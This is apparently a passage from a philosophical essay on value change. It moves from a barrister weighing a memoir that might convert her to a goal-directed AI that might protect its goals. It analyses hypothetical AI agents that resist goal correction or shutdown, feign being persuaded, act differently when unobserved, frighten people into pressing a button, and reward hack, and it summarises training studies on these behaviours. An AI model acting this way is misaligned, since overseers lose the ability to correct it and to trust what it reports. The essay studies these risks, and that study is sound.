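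Predicting that one will choose differently is not in itself a warning sign. If carrying on as usual were worth 6 to Judith, she would currently turn down the leave, which she rates at 5. She could still expect that thinking about it would reveal a version of the leave worth 8. She would accept that version, and her opinion of the leave as a whole needn't have changed.

It also matters whether Judith, by her present values, approves of the process that would change them. As a barrister, she approves of hearing the other side, checking what witnesses say and taking time over a verdict. She disapproves of verdicts that depend on which advocate had the nicer voice. If the memoir would change her values in the way a nice voice sways a verdict, she has grounds for treating the result as something done to her rather than something she found out.

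She has to judge the process before knowing its result, since otherwise she could approve only of whatever confirmed her present values. But her standards for judging processes may be bad. Someone brought up to believe that obeying the elders is how to learn what matters will approve of being told what to want. A dogmatist may disapprove of all argument, including arguments that would show him what his own principles imply.

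Judith can also ask whether her later self could explain the change to her. The explanation has to give her a reason to change, because almost any change can be explained by its causes. "You always hated being told what to think, and here nobody does that" appeals to something she already cares about, while "After a few weeks you stop missing your work" is only a prediction. She can't consult her later self, but she can ask people who have already gone through the change what they would say to their earlier selves.

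This standard is demanding for anything people learn through experience. An aspirant in Callard's sense, listening to music she doesn't yet appreciate, couldn't give or follow the full explanation at the start. A poor explanation may therefore mean only that the point is hard to put into words.

### Argument, love, addiction and indoctrination

In the table, a yes counts towards refinement and a no towards replacement.

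| | Direction unpredictable | Present values endorse the process | Explainable to the earlier self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral argument | Not always | Usually | Usually |
| Falling in love | Partly | Usually | Partly |
| Addiction | No | No | Only its causes |
| Indoctrination | Only to someone who doesn't know the aim | Only if he misunderstands the process or already approves of submission | Often, and fluently |

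Suppose a man eats meat but thinks it wrong to cause suffering for trivial reasons. A friend offers him an argument about factory farms, and he knows that most people who hear it eat less meat afterwards. He can predict which way he will change, which suggests that the argument would replace his values rather than reveal them. But he approves of listening to arguments, and his later self could explain the change by a principle he already holds. He should treat the prediction as advice and, if he trusts the people who were persuaded, think somewhat worse of factory farming before he hears the argument. Once he has fully adjusted, he can no longer predict which way the argument will move him.

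Other moral arguments are harder to classify. Suppose someone persuades him that everyone's suffering matters equally, then argues that he therefore owes a stranger as much as he owes his daughter. He could accept the conclusion or reject the principle. His old values include both the principle and his special concern for his daughter, and they may not settle which he should give up. If he drops the special concern, he could explain why to his earlier self, who could reply with an equally good reason for keeping it. In such cases there may be no fact about whether he has discovered what he valued or replaced part of it.

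Falling in love passes the endorsement test more easily than the other two. Before meeting anyone, Judith can predict that if she fell in love she would care about that person's welfare for its own sake, though she can't predict who it would be. She could later tell her earlier self that he is funny and kind, but her earlier self knows several funny and kind men and could ask why this one should matter more. Falling in love is therefore value replacement, but most people want to be capable of love and approve of coming to love someone by getting to know them. So the endorsement test can show that a replacement is welcome, but not that the change is a refinement.

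All three tests count against becoming addicted. A person offered a highly addictive drug can predict that he would come to want more of it, and he doesn't approve of acquiring wants that way. An addict can tell him how craving develops without giving him a reason to crave. But many addicts never come to value the drug and want to give it up. London and Mohseni mention a distinction that John Dewey and James Tufts drew between people who struggle to act on their judgment and people who are unsure how to reconcile their values. An addict who wants to stop is in the first group. He knows what he values, so reflecting on it is unlikely to help him much, and he may do better to give someone else control of his money.

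Indoctrination is the most troublesome case, because a recruit who doesn't recognise it may think it passes every test. He believes he has come to an open discussion. He doesn't know what the organisers want him to conclude, he approves of discussion, and by the end of the month he can explain his new beliefs at length. An observer who knows the organisers' methods would predict the outcome on the first day and point out that the recruit never agreed to be kept short of sleep and away from his friends. So the first two tests depend on knowing how the process works. It helps to ask whether the same methods would have made him just as devoted to a rival sect. If so, the merits of the doctrine probably had little to do with his conversion.

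The explanation test is also risky when the explainers are persuasive. If Judith asks the seven people who stayed why she should want to join them, their answers could convert her as surely as the memoir could. She could instead send a colleague to ask, and have him report only whether their reasons appeal to things she already cares about. Suppose he says that four of them discovered they had always wanted what the community offers, and the other three could say only that their old concerns had faded. Then four of the ten visitors refined their values and three replaced them. If Judith took those proportions as her own chances, her credence that the memoir would replace her values would fall from 0.7 to 0.3. In the example of the year's leave, reading the memoir would then be worth 6.2, so she should read it.

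## Why a goal-directed AI would protect its goals, and when that means refusing knowledge

Unlike Judith, a capable AI system might be able to copy itself, back up its values and edit them, and its goal might be much simpler than hers. Suppose a charity puts an AI agent in charge of its legal-aid budget, and the agent's only final goal is that accused people get a proper defence. It has to decide whether to fund the new legal-aid office. It would learn from the former trustee's memoir whether the office's other funding is secure, but reading the memoir might also leave it wanting to spend the budget on houses of silence. If a text could do that to a machine, would the agent have reason not to read it?

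### The argument for protecting goals

Omohundro and Bostrom give much the same argument that an agent with a final goal has reason to keep it:

1. The agent has a final goal that concerns the future, and it takes whichever act it expects to serve that goal best.
2. What it does later will depend on the goals it has then.
3. If it acquires different final goals, it will stop working for its present one, which will probably go less well as a result.
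4. When it considers a change to its goals, it judges the change by the goals it has now.
5. So, other things equal, it has an instrumental reason to prevent the change.

An agent can have reason to protect its goal even if it isn't fond of the goal and doesn't value goal stability for its own sake. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of an AI that wants only to fill the world with titanium cubes. There will probably be more cubes if some agents want cubes. The AI is one of those agents, so it should want to keep wanting cubes.

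An intelligent machine would need a standard for "better" before it could pick a better goal. This weakens the objection to step 4 that such a machine might notice its goal is pointless and replace it. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that makes paperclips and considers switching to thumbtacks. Its goal is still to make paperclips, so it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and the old goal would probably lead to more.

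The usual illustration is about Gandhi, who doesn't want people to be murdered. In the version in *Preference stability*, someone offers him a pill that he knows would make him want to kill. He expects that if he took it, he would murder people. He currently regards that as bad, so he refuses. It makes no difference to him that he might be satisfied with the murders afterwards.

Gandhi might refuse the pill because he wants as few people as possible to be killed, or because he is unwilling to kill whatever the consequences. The forum writer erratio asks whether anything could persuade him to take it, for instance if he were the only person who could kill a researcher about to complete a dangerous AI. If he cares only about the number of deaths, he should take it when it would save more people than he would go on to kill, but if he refuses on principle to be a killer, he should still decline.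 Omohundro and Bostrom's argument covers only the first reason, which makes his refusal depend on whether he expects the pill to cause more deaths than it prevents.

Omohundro also argues that capable systems will come to have a clear utility function even if nobody gives them one. Suppose a system prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will drive in circles, wasting time and energy, and other agents can exploit it. A system that can examine and modify itself will look for such weaknesses and remove them if that doesn't take too many resources, until it behaves like an expected utility maximiser. Bostrom is less confident about the similar argument for coherent beliefs. An agent that never bets, or doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker, loses little by having some incoherent beliefs and saves the effort of fixing them. The same is presumably true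 of incoherent preferences that nobody exploits.

Omohundro calls goal protection a "drive", meaning a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. Bostrom thinks the word is misleading, because most people have good reason to fill in their tax returns but nobody would say they have a drive to do so. Similarly, an AI can protect its goals just because it has worked out that keeping them will help achieve them, without feeling any pull to keep them.

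How often it would help is less clear. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that instrumental rationality biases even an agent with random desires towards preserving them, but this is much weaker than a guarantee. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) identifies a gap in the parallel argument about self-preservation, which is that what serves one of an agent's goals may not serve all of them taken together. The argument about preserving goals has the same gap. If the charity's agent also had a final goal of obeying the trustees, it might let them change its goal about accused people, because complying would serve its goals as a whole better than resisting.

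### When an agent would change its own goals

Bostrom allows several exceptions. An agent might delete part of its utility function if that part is unlikely to be worth the storage it takes up. The charity's agent could drop its detailed preferences about defending pirates. An agent might also have a final goal about what its goals should be, like the agent that wants to become compassionate. It might change its goals to please or frustrate other agents who care what those goals are. And if it might miss out on deals because others can't trust it, it could adopt keeping its word as a final goal and let them verify that it has.

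Bostrom also suggests that an agent following evidential decision theory might adopt goals that benefit similar agents elsewhere in the universe, because doing so would be evidence that they will do the same for it. But he notes that it could get the same result by acting at each moment as if it had those goals. The same reply seems to apply to the other exceptions, since an agent that would gain by behaving differently could do so without changing its goals.

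Miller and colleagues answer that changing an agent's goals can sometimes itself serve the goals it has now. Suppose a villain with a gun and a scanner that reads utility functions threatens to destroy everything you value unless you change your utility function. You can't fool the scanner by pretending, so by your present values you should change. They think an agent will usually have reason to change its goals in this way only if it cares how others treat it and others can at least partly see what it wants.

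They give many examples of agents that would benefit from changing their own goals. An AGI promises to reward Alice if she is nice to it, but Alice knows that it will have no reason to reward her afterwards, so she isn't nice. If it visibly changed its utility function so that it would hate to break its word, she would believe the promise. In another example, two agents have to agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that would visibly be miserable with less than $80 will probably get $80, though two such agents would both get nothing. In the oddest example, a paperclip maker expects to meet enemies, so it makes itself detest green paperclips. Its enemies then produce green paperclips to hurt it, which serves its original goal of having more paperclips.

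Miller and colleagues present these as counterexamples to a strong reading of Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. In each one, the agent judges by its old goal that the change would serve that goal, so the examples don't count against step 4. But they limit how often we should expect agents to keep their goals. An AGI far more powerful than everyone else would rarely need to change for others' benefit, while one struggling to survive among equals might give up almost all of its original utility function.

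A series of changes can also leave an agent with goals it would never have accepted at the start. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker that form an alliance in which each gives equal weight to both products. They then meet a powerful AGI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree because they expect so many extra thumbtacks that their current goals favour the deal. The former paperclip maker now wants to destroy paperclips, although it approved of every step. It could have prevented this by building in a rule, at the first change, that it would accept a further change only if its original goal favoured it as well. If it had instead made later changes easier, its ally would have had less reason to trust the first change, because the paperclip maker's new fondness for thumbtacks might not have lasted.

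The charity's agent can't win anyone's trust by reading the memoir in private. If the trustees threatened to switch it off unless it read the memoir in front of them, and they could check the effect, it might have reason to read. It couldn't defend anybody once switched off, so it would do better to adopt a goal that still gave accused people some weight.

### From refusing modification to refusing knowledge

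The five steps don't mention what causes the change of goals. It could be a pill, an edit to the agent's code or something it reads. But the pill would have taught Gandhi nothing, whereas knowledge usually helps an agent to achieve its goals, and Bostrom expects agents to value many kinds of information for that reason. So the argument supports refusing knowledge only when four conditions hold:

- The knowledge would replace the agent's final goals, and not just change its plans or show it more exactly what its goals imply.
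- The agent can foresee this before it learns what the knowledge is.
- By its present goals, the expected loss is greater than the expected gain.
- It has no safer way to get the gain.

It is hard for an agent to foresee that reading something would change its goals, because it needs evidence about the effect of text it hasn't read, such as what happened to similar systems that read it. If it could work out the exact passage that would convert it, it would in effect have read that passage already. Less capable agents may not foresee the change at all. *Preference stability* describes agents that would want to preserve their goals but don't understand which changes to themselves would preserve them. Such an agent might read the memoir and come to want something else without ever having considered refusing.

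The agent's loss and gain can be the same as those in Judith's table, with the houses of silence in place of the community. So if the agent will make only this decision, it should refuse, as Judith should, when the chance of conversion, *p*, is above one in four.

An agent that will go on making decisions has much more to lose. Suppose it will make *N* decisions, each worth 6 without further information. The memoir helps only with the one at hand, but conversion would be permanent and would make all of them worth 0. Then refusing is worth 6*N*, and reading is worth

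(1 − *p*)(8 + 6(*N* − 1)) = (1 − *p*)(6*N* + 2)

So it should refuse if *p* is above 1/(3*N* + 1), which is one in 31 with ten decisions ahead and one in 301 with a hundred. Omohundro makes the same point about an agent that edits its own software: a subtle mistake about its goals could make it behave badly, by its present standards, for the rest of its existence. If the memoir instead improved every decision from 6 to 8, the benefit would last as long as the damage, and the threshold would stay at one in four however many decisions were ahead.

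### Safer ways to use the knowledge

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose again that the agent has one decision to make, and that its chance of conversion is 0.7. These are the expected values if each method works perfectly:

| What the agent does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Refuses the memoir | 6 |
| Reads it without precautions | 2.4 |
| Commits to a policy, then reads | 8 |
| Has another system read it and report only which act to take | 8 |
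| Tests it on a copy, and reads only if the copy's goals survive | 6.6 |
| Reads, then gets its old goals back but keeps the news | 8 |
| Reads, then returns to a complete backup if converted | 6.6 |

The agent could commit itself by writing a rule that funds the office if the other money is secure and the existing lawyers if it isn't, then handing the budget to a simple program that follows the rule. If the commitment holds with probability *b*, reading is worth 2.4 + 5.6*b*, which beats refusing when *b* is above about 0.64. That may be hard to achieve, because a converted agent would have all the skill of the agent that made the commitment. Omohundro warns people who hope to stop an AI from modifying itself that it will treat barriers as problems to solve, and the same applies to barriers it put up under earlier goals. The program also needs information about the funding, and if that comes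 from the agent, a converted agent can lie. Even if the rule holds, it covers only this year's budget, so a converted agent could still redirect next year's.

The agent can avoid some of this by delegating the reading, as Judith could to a friend. Bostrom observes that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for knowledge of its own, and here the agent would need only one word of advice. But the reader could be converted too. The agent can limit the damage by refusing to consider any option except funding the office and keeping its existing lawyers. At worst, a converted reader would then always recommend the wrong one. The agent would keep its lawyers when the office was secure, which is worth 6, and fund the office when it wasn't, which is worth 0, for an average of 3. If *q* is the chance that the reader is converted, delegating is worth 8(1 − *q*) + 3*q*, or 8 − 5*q*,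 which is better than refusing as long as *q* is below 0.4. The agent still loses everything else in the memoir, and it can't check the reader's reasoning without being exposed to it.

The agent could find out what the memoir would do to it by having a copy read it first. In three cases out of ten the copy's goals survive, so the agent reads and gets 8. Otherwise it declines and gets 6. The average is only 6.6 because the test can't make reading safe when it isn't. If a converted copy passes as unchanged with probability *f*, the average falls to 6.6 − 4.2*f*, which is worse than refusing without a test once *f* is above one in seven. A converted copy has a motive to pass, since the original would then read the memoir and adopt the copy's new goals. *Preference stability* counts creating only agents with similar goals as part of goal protection, and this test knowingly risks creating a capable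 agent with different ones.

The agent's last option is to read first and restore its goals afterwards. Restoring a complete backup made before reading would bring back its old goals but erase the news about the funding. If it could restore its goals and keep the news, it would get the full 8, but if the news helped convert it, it might convert again. Either way, something other than the agent has to carry out the restoration, because once converted it won't want its old goals back. Miller and colleagues consider a hidden program that would later return an AGI to its earlier utility function. They predict that AGIs will use resources to search themselves for such programs, which makes the programs less reliable. With a complete backup, restoration has to succeed more than six times in seven for reading to be better than refusing.

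Delegating to a narrow program looks best where it is possible. It could search the memoir for a sentence about the office's funding and report what it finds, and might have no goals for the memoir to change. The other methods all risk creating a capable system with new goals, and then depend on containing, detecting or reversing the change. So the agent has reason to refuse outright mainly when it can't say in advance what it wants to know, because a narrow program would then have nothing to search for.

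### Is it irrational to abandon a goal?

Omohundro and Bostrom want their argument to cover agents with almost any goal, however pointless, so it can't assume that an agent has good reasons for its goal. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. They object that the argument relies only on means-rationality, which they claim never forbids an agent from dropping a goal.

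Suppose the charity's agent drops its goal on Monday and spends the budget on houses of silence on Tuesday. Dropping the goal doesn't yet deprive anyone of a lawyer, and by the time the agent fails to pay for lawyers, it no longer has a goal that requires them. So it never fails to take a means required by a goal it has at the time.

The natural reply is that the agent acts irrationally on Monday, because it drops the goal while it still wants accused people to have lawyers and can see that fewer of them will as a result. An agent that threw away the only password to the charity's account on Monday would already be irrational then, even though in that case too nobody would go without a lawyer until Tuesday. Southan and colleagues think a goal is unlike other means, because an agent without the password still has a goal it can't achieve, while an agent that has dropped the goal isn't failing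 to achieve anything.

Whether that difference matters depends on what it is to have a goal. If the agent wants accused people to have lawyers, then Tuesday is a bad day by that goal, whether or not anybody still has it. If the agent wants only to satisfy whatever goals it has at the time, Tuesday is fine. Let U₀ be its utility function now, Uₜ its utility function at a later time *t*, and *s*ₜ the state of the world at that time. An agent that cares about lawyers maximises

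Σ U₀(*s*ₜ)

and has reason to protect its goal. An agent that cares about satisfying its goals of the moment maximises

Σ Uₜ(*s*ₜ)

and might do best to start wanting something that is bound to happen anyway. Gandhi is plainly an agent of the U₀ kind, and so is anyone who buys life insurance for the sake of their children. Southan and colleagues don't have to say that rational agents use the other formula, since they claim only that dropping a goal isn't irrational.

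The reply seems right for agents that evaluate the future by U₀, which are the agents Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind. Even if Southan and colleagues are correct about rationality, they have shown that an agent may rationally drop its goal, not that it will. The charity's agent would still decline the memoir if it chose its acts by U₀, even if reading the memoir would also be rational. But their paper makes it harder to infer that an instrumentally rational system will protect its goals, because that inference also needs a premise about the kind of goals the system has.

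### Whether learned systems have goals to protect

Whatever a modern AI system ends up pursuing comes from its training, not from a utility function written by programmers. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* limits its claims to future systems with a utility function over states of affairs, and excludes the reinforcement learners of its time, whose only goal was to maximise expected reward. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* concedes that real AIs won't have utility functions that programmers can set as they like. It compares simple models that assume such functions to textbook problems about a perfect sphere on a frictionless slope, because someone who can't solve the simple problems will do even worse with real ones.

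*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that an agent has a mix of values, which in practice require compromises and sometimes random choices. It rejects the picture of an agent as a unified optimiser whose one overriding goal determines everything else it wants. A system that pursued only one goal, such as making paperclips, would never be useful outside a very small niche.

An agent with many values can still have a reason to protect them. Judith's many values gave her a reason to decline the memoir. The supplement makes a similar point about people, who wouldn't want their way of weighing moral arguments changed so that they responded only to arguments about cubes. An AI with complicated, evolving preferences would want them to keep evolving in its own way. It might welcome some changes and resist others, much as Judith would welcome a good argument and resist a drug.

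The objection is more serious for a system that has no lasting goals. Suppose the same model works for the charity on Monday and for a prosecutor's office on Tuesday, and pursues whatever goal its instructions set. Step 4 requires the system to have a goal now that extends beyond the present task. If its goal lasts only as long as the task, it has a reason to avoid the memoir only until the task is over. If its goal changes whenever somebody gives it a new document, it may not keep any goal long enough to protect it.

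Omohundro would expect an incoherent system to become more coherent as it grew more capable, but that depends on how much the incoherence hinders it. Researchers have seen at least one language model act to preserve its preferences during training, which suggests that a learned system can protect its preferences without having a neat utility function. So it seems safer to treat goal protection as a matter of degree. The more consistently a system pursues one thing across tasks, and the further ahead it plans, the better the argument for goal protection applies to it.

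### Correcting a system by explaining its mistake

Suppose the charity's trustees wanted an agent that cared about proper defence, but training produced one that cares only about acquittals. It has started paying for lawyers who intimidate witnesses. The trustees would like to explain to it what went wrong.

That would work if the agent had made a factual mistake. If it paid those lawyers because it had misread the figures and thought that intimidation won cases, it would welcome the correction, since it could then win more cases. Miller and colleagues draw the same contrast with an AGI that is about to turn you into paperclips. If it is doing so because of an error in its maths, you can save yourself by pointing out the error. If it is doing so because it wants paperclips, you would have to show that sparing you will eventually lead to more of them.

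But the trustees' real complaint is about the agent's final goal. When they tell it that they meant proper defence and not acquittals, it may understand and believe them but carry on, because it still wants acquittals. An explanation good enough to change what it wants would work against its present goal. If the agent can foresee that, it has the same reason to avoid the explanation as it had to avoid the memoir.

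The trustees would do better with an agent whose final goal was to do what they intend. For that agent, learning that they meant proper defence would be value refinement, so it would have good reason to listen to them. But designing an agent that stays open to correction has proved difficult even in theory. The supplement describes attempts to design a simplified version, in which an AI pursues one utility function, U1, until someone presses a button, and then pursues another, U2.

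If the button simply replaces U1 with U2, the AI will try to stop anyone from pressing it, because the future scores higher on U1 if nobody does. A programmer might instead give the AI a single function that equals U1 if the button stays unpressed and U2 if someone presses it. The AI then no longer minds the swap, but it prefers whichever function is easier to score well on. If that is U2, it will try to get someone to press the button, perhaps by frightening them. Scaling the two functions so that the AI expects the same score from each works only until its next setback, when it expects less from U1 and wants the button pressed. Workshops at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where the problem's proposers worked, produced no good solution, though the proposers don't regard the problem as exhausted.

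The same difficulties arise if an explanation replaces the button. An agent that learns its goals from what people tell it might remove the part of itself that listens. It might steer people into saying they want something easy. Or it might predict early on what it would eventually learn, adopt that conclusion, and ignore people who protest that they set up the learning badly.

An agent that openly refused to hear the trustees' explanation would also let them infer that it expected to change its mind and didn't want to. A shrewder agent would agree to hear the explanation, have a narrow program strip out anything dangerous, and answer as though it had been persuaded. The trustees therefore can't rely on its willingness to listen or on its agreement. They would have to check which lawyers it pays afterwards, including when it thinks nobody is watching. If they still control its training, they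 can also change its goal without persuading it. They lose that option if the agent gains control of its training, and if it also controls what it reads, it can refuse the explanation too.

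## Whether information alone can change an artificial agent's goals

The example of the charity's agent assumed that the memoir could change the agent's goals. Whether a text could do this to a real machine depends partly on an old dispute about motivation, but much more on where the machine's goals are stored and how text can affect them.

### Can a belief produce a desire?

On the Humean view, named after David Hume, beliefs alone never produce a new final desire. An agent can use them only to work out how to get what it already wants. The usual argument is that we should change our beliefs to fit the world, but try to change the world to fit our desires. If Judith believes that her client has a lawyer and he doesn't, she should change her belief, but if she wants him to have one, she should find him one. She couldn't learn from a complete description of the world which parts of it to change,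 so two people could agree about every fact and still want different things.

Opponents of the Humean view think that some beliefs motivate people by themselves, and their main examples are moral beliefs. Suppose Judith is cross-examining a frightened witness and realises that she is being cruel. She stops, apparently without needing a separate desire to avoid cruelty. A Humean will say that she already had that desire, or at least a general desire to do whatever is right. Opponents reply that a decent person stops for the witness's sake, and that it would be odd to stop only to satisfy a general desire to do right.

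Humeans can point to depression. A depressed doctor may believe as firmly as ever that she ought to visit her patients, yet feel no inclination to get up. If the belief alone was enough to move her before she became depressed, it should be enough now. Opponents have to say that moral beliefs motivate only people whose minds are working normally, and a Humean will suspect that "working normally" means having the relevant desire.

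The two views lead to different predictions about a machine. Suppose again that the charity's agent cares only about acquittals and pays lawyers who intimidate witnesses. If the Humeans are right, the agent could learn everything about justice and keep paying those lawyers. If their opponents are right, an agent that truly grasped that intimidation is wrong would have some motivation to stop. But if it didn't stop, they could say it hadn't truly grasped that intimidation is wrong, which makes their prediction hard to test.

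Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Humeans can accept this easily, but he argues that it could be true even if their view of motivation is wrong. The agent's desire for acquittals might be strong enough to override any motivation that came from a moral belief. Or the agent might become very intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that motivate, or have a mind so alien that it contains nothing much like beliefs and desires. But the thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it doesn't imply that a particular machine will keep its goals when it learns something.

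The Humean view doesn't rule out conversion either. A Humean can agree that the memoir might give Judith new desires, as a blow to the head might, and deny only that she could have inferred those desires from what she read. So even if Hume was right, we still have to ask what changes a text could cause inside a given machine.

### A goal stored apart from beliefs

Suppose programmers gave the charity's agent a model of the world, which it updates on evidence, and a utility function, which evidence can't change. Reading the memoir might change its credence that the office has secure funding, or that people are happy in houses of silence, but the agent would still assign the same utility to an accused person getting a proper defence. The agent would be Humean by design, whether or not people are. If it learned a moral fact, it would add the fact to its model of the world, and its utility function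 would stay the same.

But a utility function assigns numbers to things or states in the agent's model of the world, and learning can remove them from that model. The set of things and states in the model is the agent's ontology. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its goal is about the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model, in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects and may not appear at all, it no longer has an obvious way to tell which states it prefers. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. An agent that wanted to save souls would face one if it came to believe that souls don't exist.

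His proposal is to translate the old goal into the new model. For each new state *s*, the agent estimates the probability φ(*r* | *s*) that it corresponds to an old state *r*, and then calculates

U_new(*s*) = Σ φ(*r* | *s*) × U_old(*r*)

A new state gets the average utility of the old states it might correspond to. The agent picks the translation that makes the two models match as closely as possible. The same action should lead to corresponding states in both models, and corresponding states should produce the same sensor readings.

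de Blanc tries this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places to stand. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to stand at the right end. Then it learns that there are five places. His program matches the ends with the ends, the new second place with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It splits the new middle place about evenly between the old second and third. The right end therefore gets a utility of 1 and everywhere else gets 0, as one would hope.

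The example is easy because a longer corridor still has a right end. Suppose the goal had been to stand in the third place from the left. Under the same translation, the new third place scores about 0.5 and the new fourth place scores 1, so the agent would stand in the fourth. This is what its programmer wanted only if she cared about being next to the right end, rather than about counting from the left. Both descriptions picked out the same place in the old corridor, so the utility function couldn't record which she meant.

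So a discovery can change what this kind of agent pursues without changing any stored number, and the translation rule determines the new goal. De Blanc admits that his rule is ad hoc, covers only simple models and takes too much computation for large ones. He suggests that programmers could apply a rule to every ontology the agent might adopt before switching it on. The agent would then start with a complete utility function. Discovering the fifth place would be ordinary evidence about which part of that function applied, so the agent would have no special reason to avoid studying physics.

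Programmers could also avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, since the possible inputs stay the same whatever the agent believes about the world. De Blanc rejects this because inputs are only a proxy for what people care about. An agent that wanted to receive reports of proper defences would never have an ontological crisis, but it could achieve its goal by forging the reports.

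### An agent that is unsure what it should want

Programmers could instead leave the agent uncertain about its objective and have it learn from people. Suppose its only fixed goal is to do what the trustees want. It has a credence of 0.6 that they want acquittals and 0.4 that they want a proper defence, and it gives its options these values:

| | If they want acquittals | If they want a proper defence |
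|---|---|---|
| Lawyers who intimidate witnesses | 10 | 0 |
| Careful lawyers | 4 | 8 |

The intimidating lawyers are worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average and the careful ones 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 8 = 5.6, so without further information the agent hires the intimidating ones. But it could ask the trustees first. Suppose they would object to intimidation with probability 0.9 if they want a proper defence, and 0.1 if they want acquittals. If they object, the agent's credence that they want a proper defence rises from 0.4 to 0.86, and it hires the careful lawyers. If they don't object, it hires the intimidating ones. Asking first is worth 8.52 on average, compared with 6 for not asking.

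The agent's goal was always to do what the trustees want, and the conversation only refined its estimate of what that is. To an observer, the goal may seem to have changed from acquittals to proper defence.

The agent's programmers still have to decide what it can learn and from whom. If they gave a possible objective a credence of 0, no evidence would raise that credence. And if the agent treated every persuasive passage as evidence about the trustees' wishes, the memoir could make it fund houses of silence that none of them want. This would be a factual mistake by the standard of the agent's own fixed goal. An agent that expected to make this mistake could refuse the memoir, just as Ann declined to see the first coin toss because she feared committing the gambler's fallacy.

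### When goals and evidence are both text

A language model doesn't have this separation. It is a large network of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until it is good at continuing text. If the charity's agent is a language model, the trustees' instructions, the memoir and the agent's own notes are all in its context together. Developers mark instructions with special formatting and train models to give them priority, but that priority depends on what the model has learned, since nothing like a separate utility function enforces it.

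A sentence in the memoir can give the agent evidence, as when the last chapter reveals that the office has secure funding. It can also work like an instruction, as when the author urges readers to give everything to the community. Experiments on long tasks and on persuasion measure how often models are swayed. The conversation doesn't change the model's weights, so any new goal disappears when the conversation ends unless the agent has saved it in some form of memory.

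The agent also adds text to its own context whenever it reasons, so it might arrive at a new goal without any memoir. Suppose the trustees tell it to cut the cost of each case, and it infers that they want cheaper cases in order to defend more people. Developers want agents to have this habit of working out what vague instructions are for, because it is useful, but it could also lead the agent to ask why it does what the trustees want. It can't look up the answer, because training has left only tendencies in its weights, and its developers can't read a final goal from them either. To find out, it might imagine situations far from anything in its training, such as running the whole court system, where its tendencies might produce answers that nobody has checked. It could conclude that following instructions was only a means to something else, save that conclusion and act on it from then on.

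The argument that agents protect their goals doesn't rule this out, because the agent is trying to understand its goal, not replace it.

One objection is that reasoning about a goal need not change it. You can work out why you get thirsty, and even decide that thirst is a nuisance, and still be thirsty. Developers use enormous amounts of computation to train models to follow instructions, so a model might question that tendency at length and still keep it. The reply is that people on hunger strike refuse food even though they still feel hungry, because a goal they adopted through thought overrides the drive to eat. A language-model agent also acts partly on explicitly stated goals, which it could revise.

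Whether this counts as a change of goal depends on what we mean by the agent's goal. If its goal is whatever its weights dispose it to pursue after reflection, then reasoning only reveals the goal, which already differed from what its developers intended. If its goal is the one it states and plans by, then reasoning has replaced it. The trustees lose their budget either way. They could correct a stated goal by clearing the agent's memory and repeating their instructions, but if the weights are the problem, the agent may reach the same conclusion again, and only more training would help.

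It is uncertain how likely any of this is. There are anecdotes of chatbots announcing new goals after long conversations, but it is hard to tell whether they have adopted those goals or are playing a part the user suggested. The argument also requires an agent to dwell on its final goal. Developers can train against that, though they would have to avoid making the agent worse at thinking about what its instructions are for.

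### Training models on descriptions of AI

Researchers have more direct evidence about what happens when training on a text changes a model's weights. They train an existing model further on documents that describe how AIs behave or what people want from them, then measure how the model itself behaves.

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues studied reward hacking, which is getting a high score by violating the intent of a task. They generated two large sets of documents about the AI assistant Claude. The first describes a fictional world where Claude often reward hacks, and the second describes one where it never does. The documents discuss reward hacking but don't demonstrate it. The researchers trained copies of several models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that tempted them to cheat. In one of the most capable models,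 the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on the first set and fell to 3.5% after training on the second.

These changes are real but small, and not every model followed the pattern. After more realistic further training, the effects became much weaker, and the most harmful behaviours mostly disappeared. Hu and colleagues present the work as preliminary. But in another experiment, the researchers rewarded all the models for cheating. Models trained on the first set of documents had behaved much like the others before this, but afterwards they reasoned far more about how to maximise reward. So the documents may leave a tendency that later training brings out.

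Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, found larger effects when they trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They added documents about AIs facing high-stakes choices, which made up about 1% of the training text. The AIs act as their developers would want in one version of the documents but not in the other. The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the AI's own values, and the second choice counts as misaligned.

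A model trained without the extra documents chose misaligned actions 45% of the time on questions that matched the documents' subjects. Documents about well-behaved AIs reduced this to 9%, and documents about badly behaved AIs raised it to 51%. On questions that no document covered, the documents about well-behaved AIs still reduced the rate from 40% to 6%, while those about badly behaved AIs made no difference. Much of the benefit survived further training. After that training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained without them.

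These models may not have acquired new goals. Tice and colleagues describe their questions as measuring how a model predicts that an "AI assistant" will behave, and the documents contain many AIs making such choices. A person can learn that barristers drink too much without starting to drink. But a language model acts by continuing text about an assistant, so it can come to behave as it expects assistants to behave.

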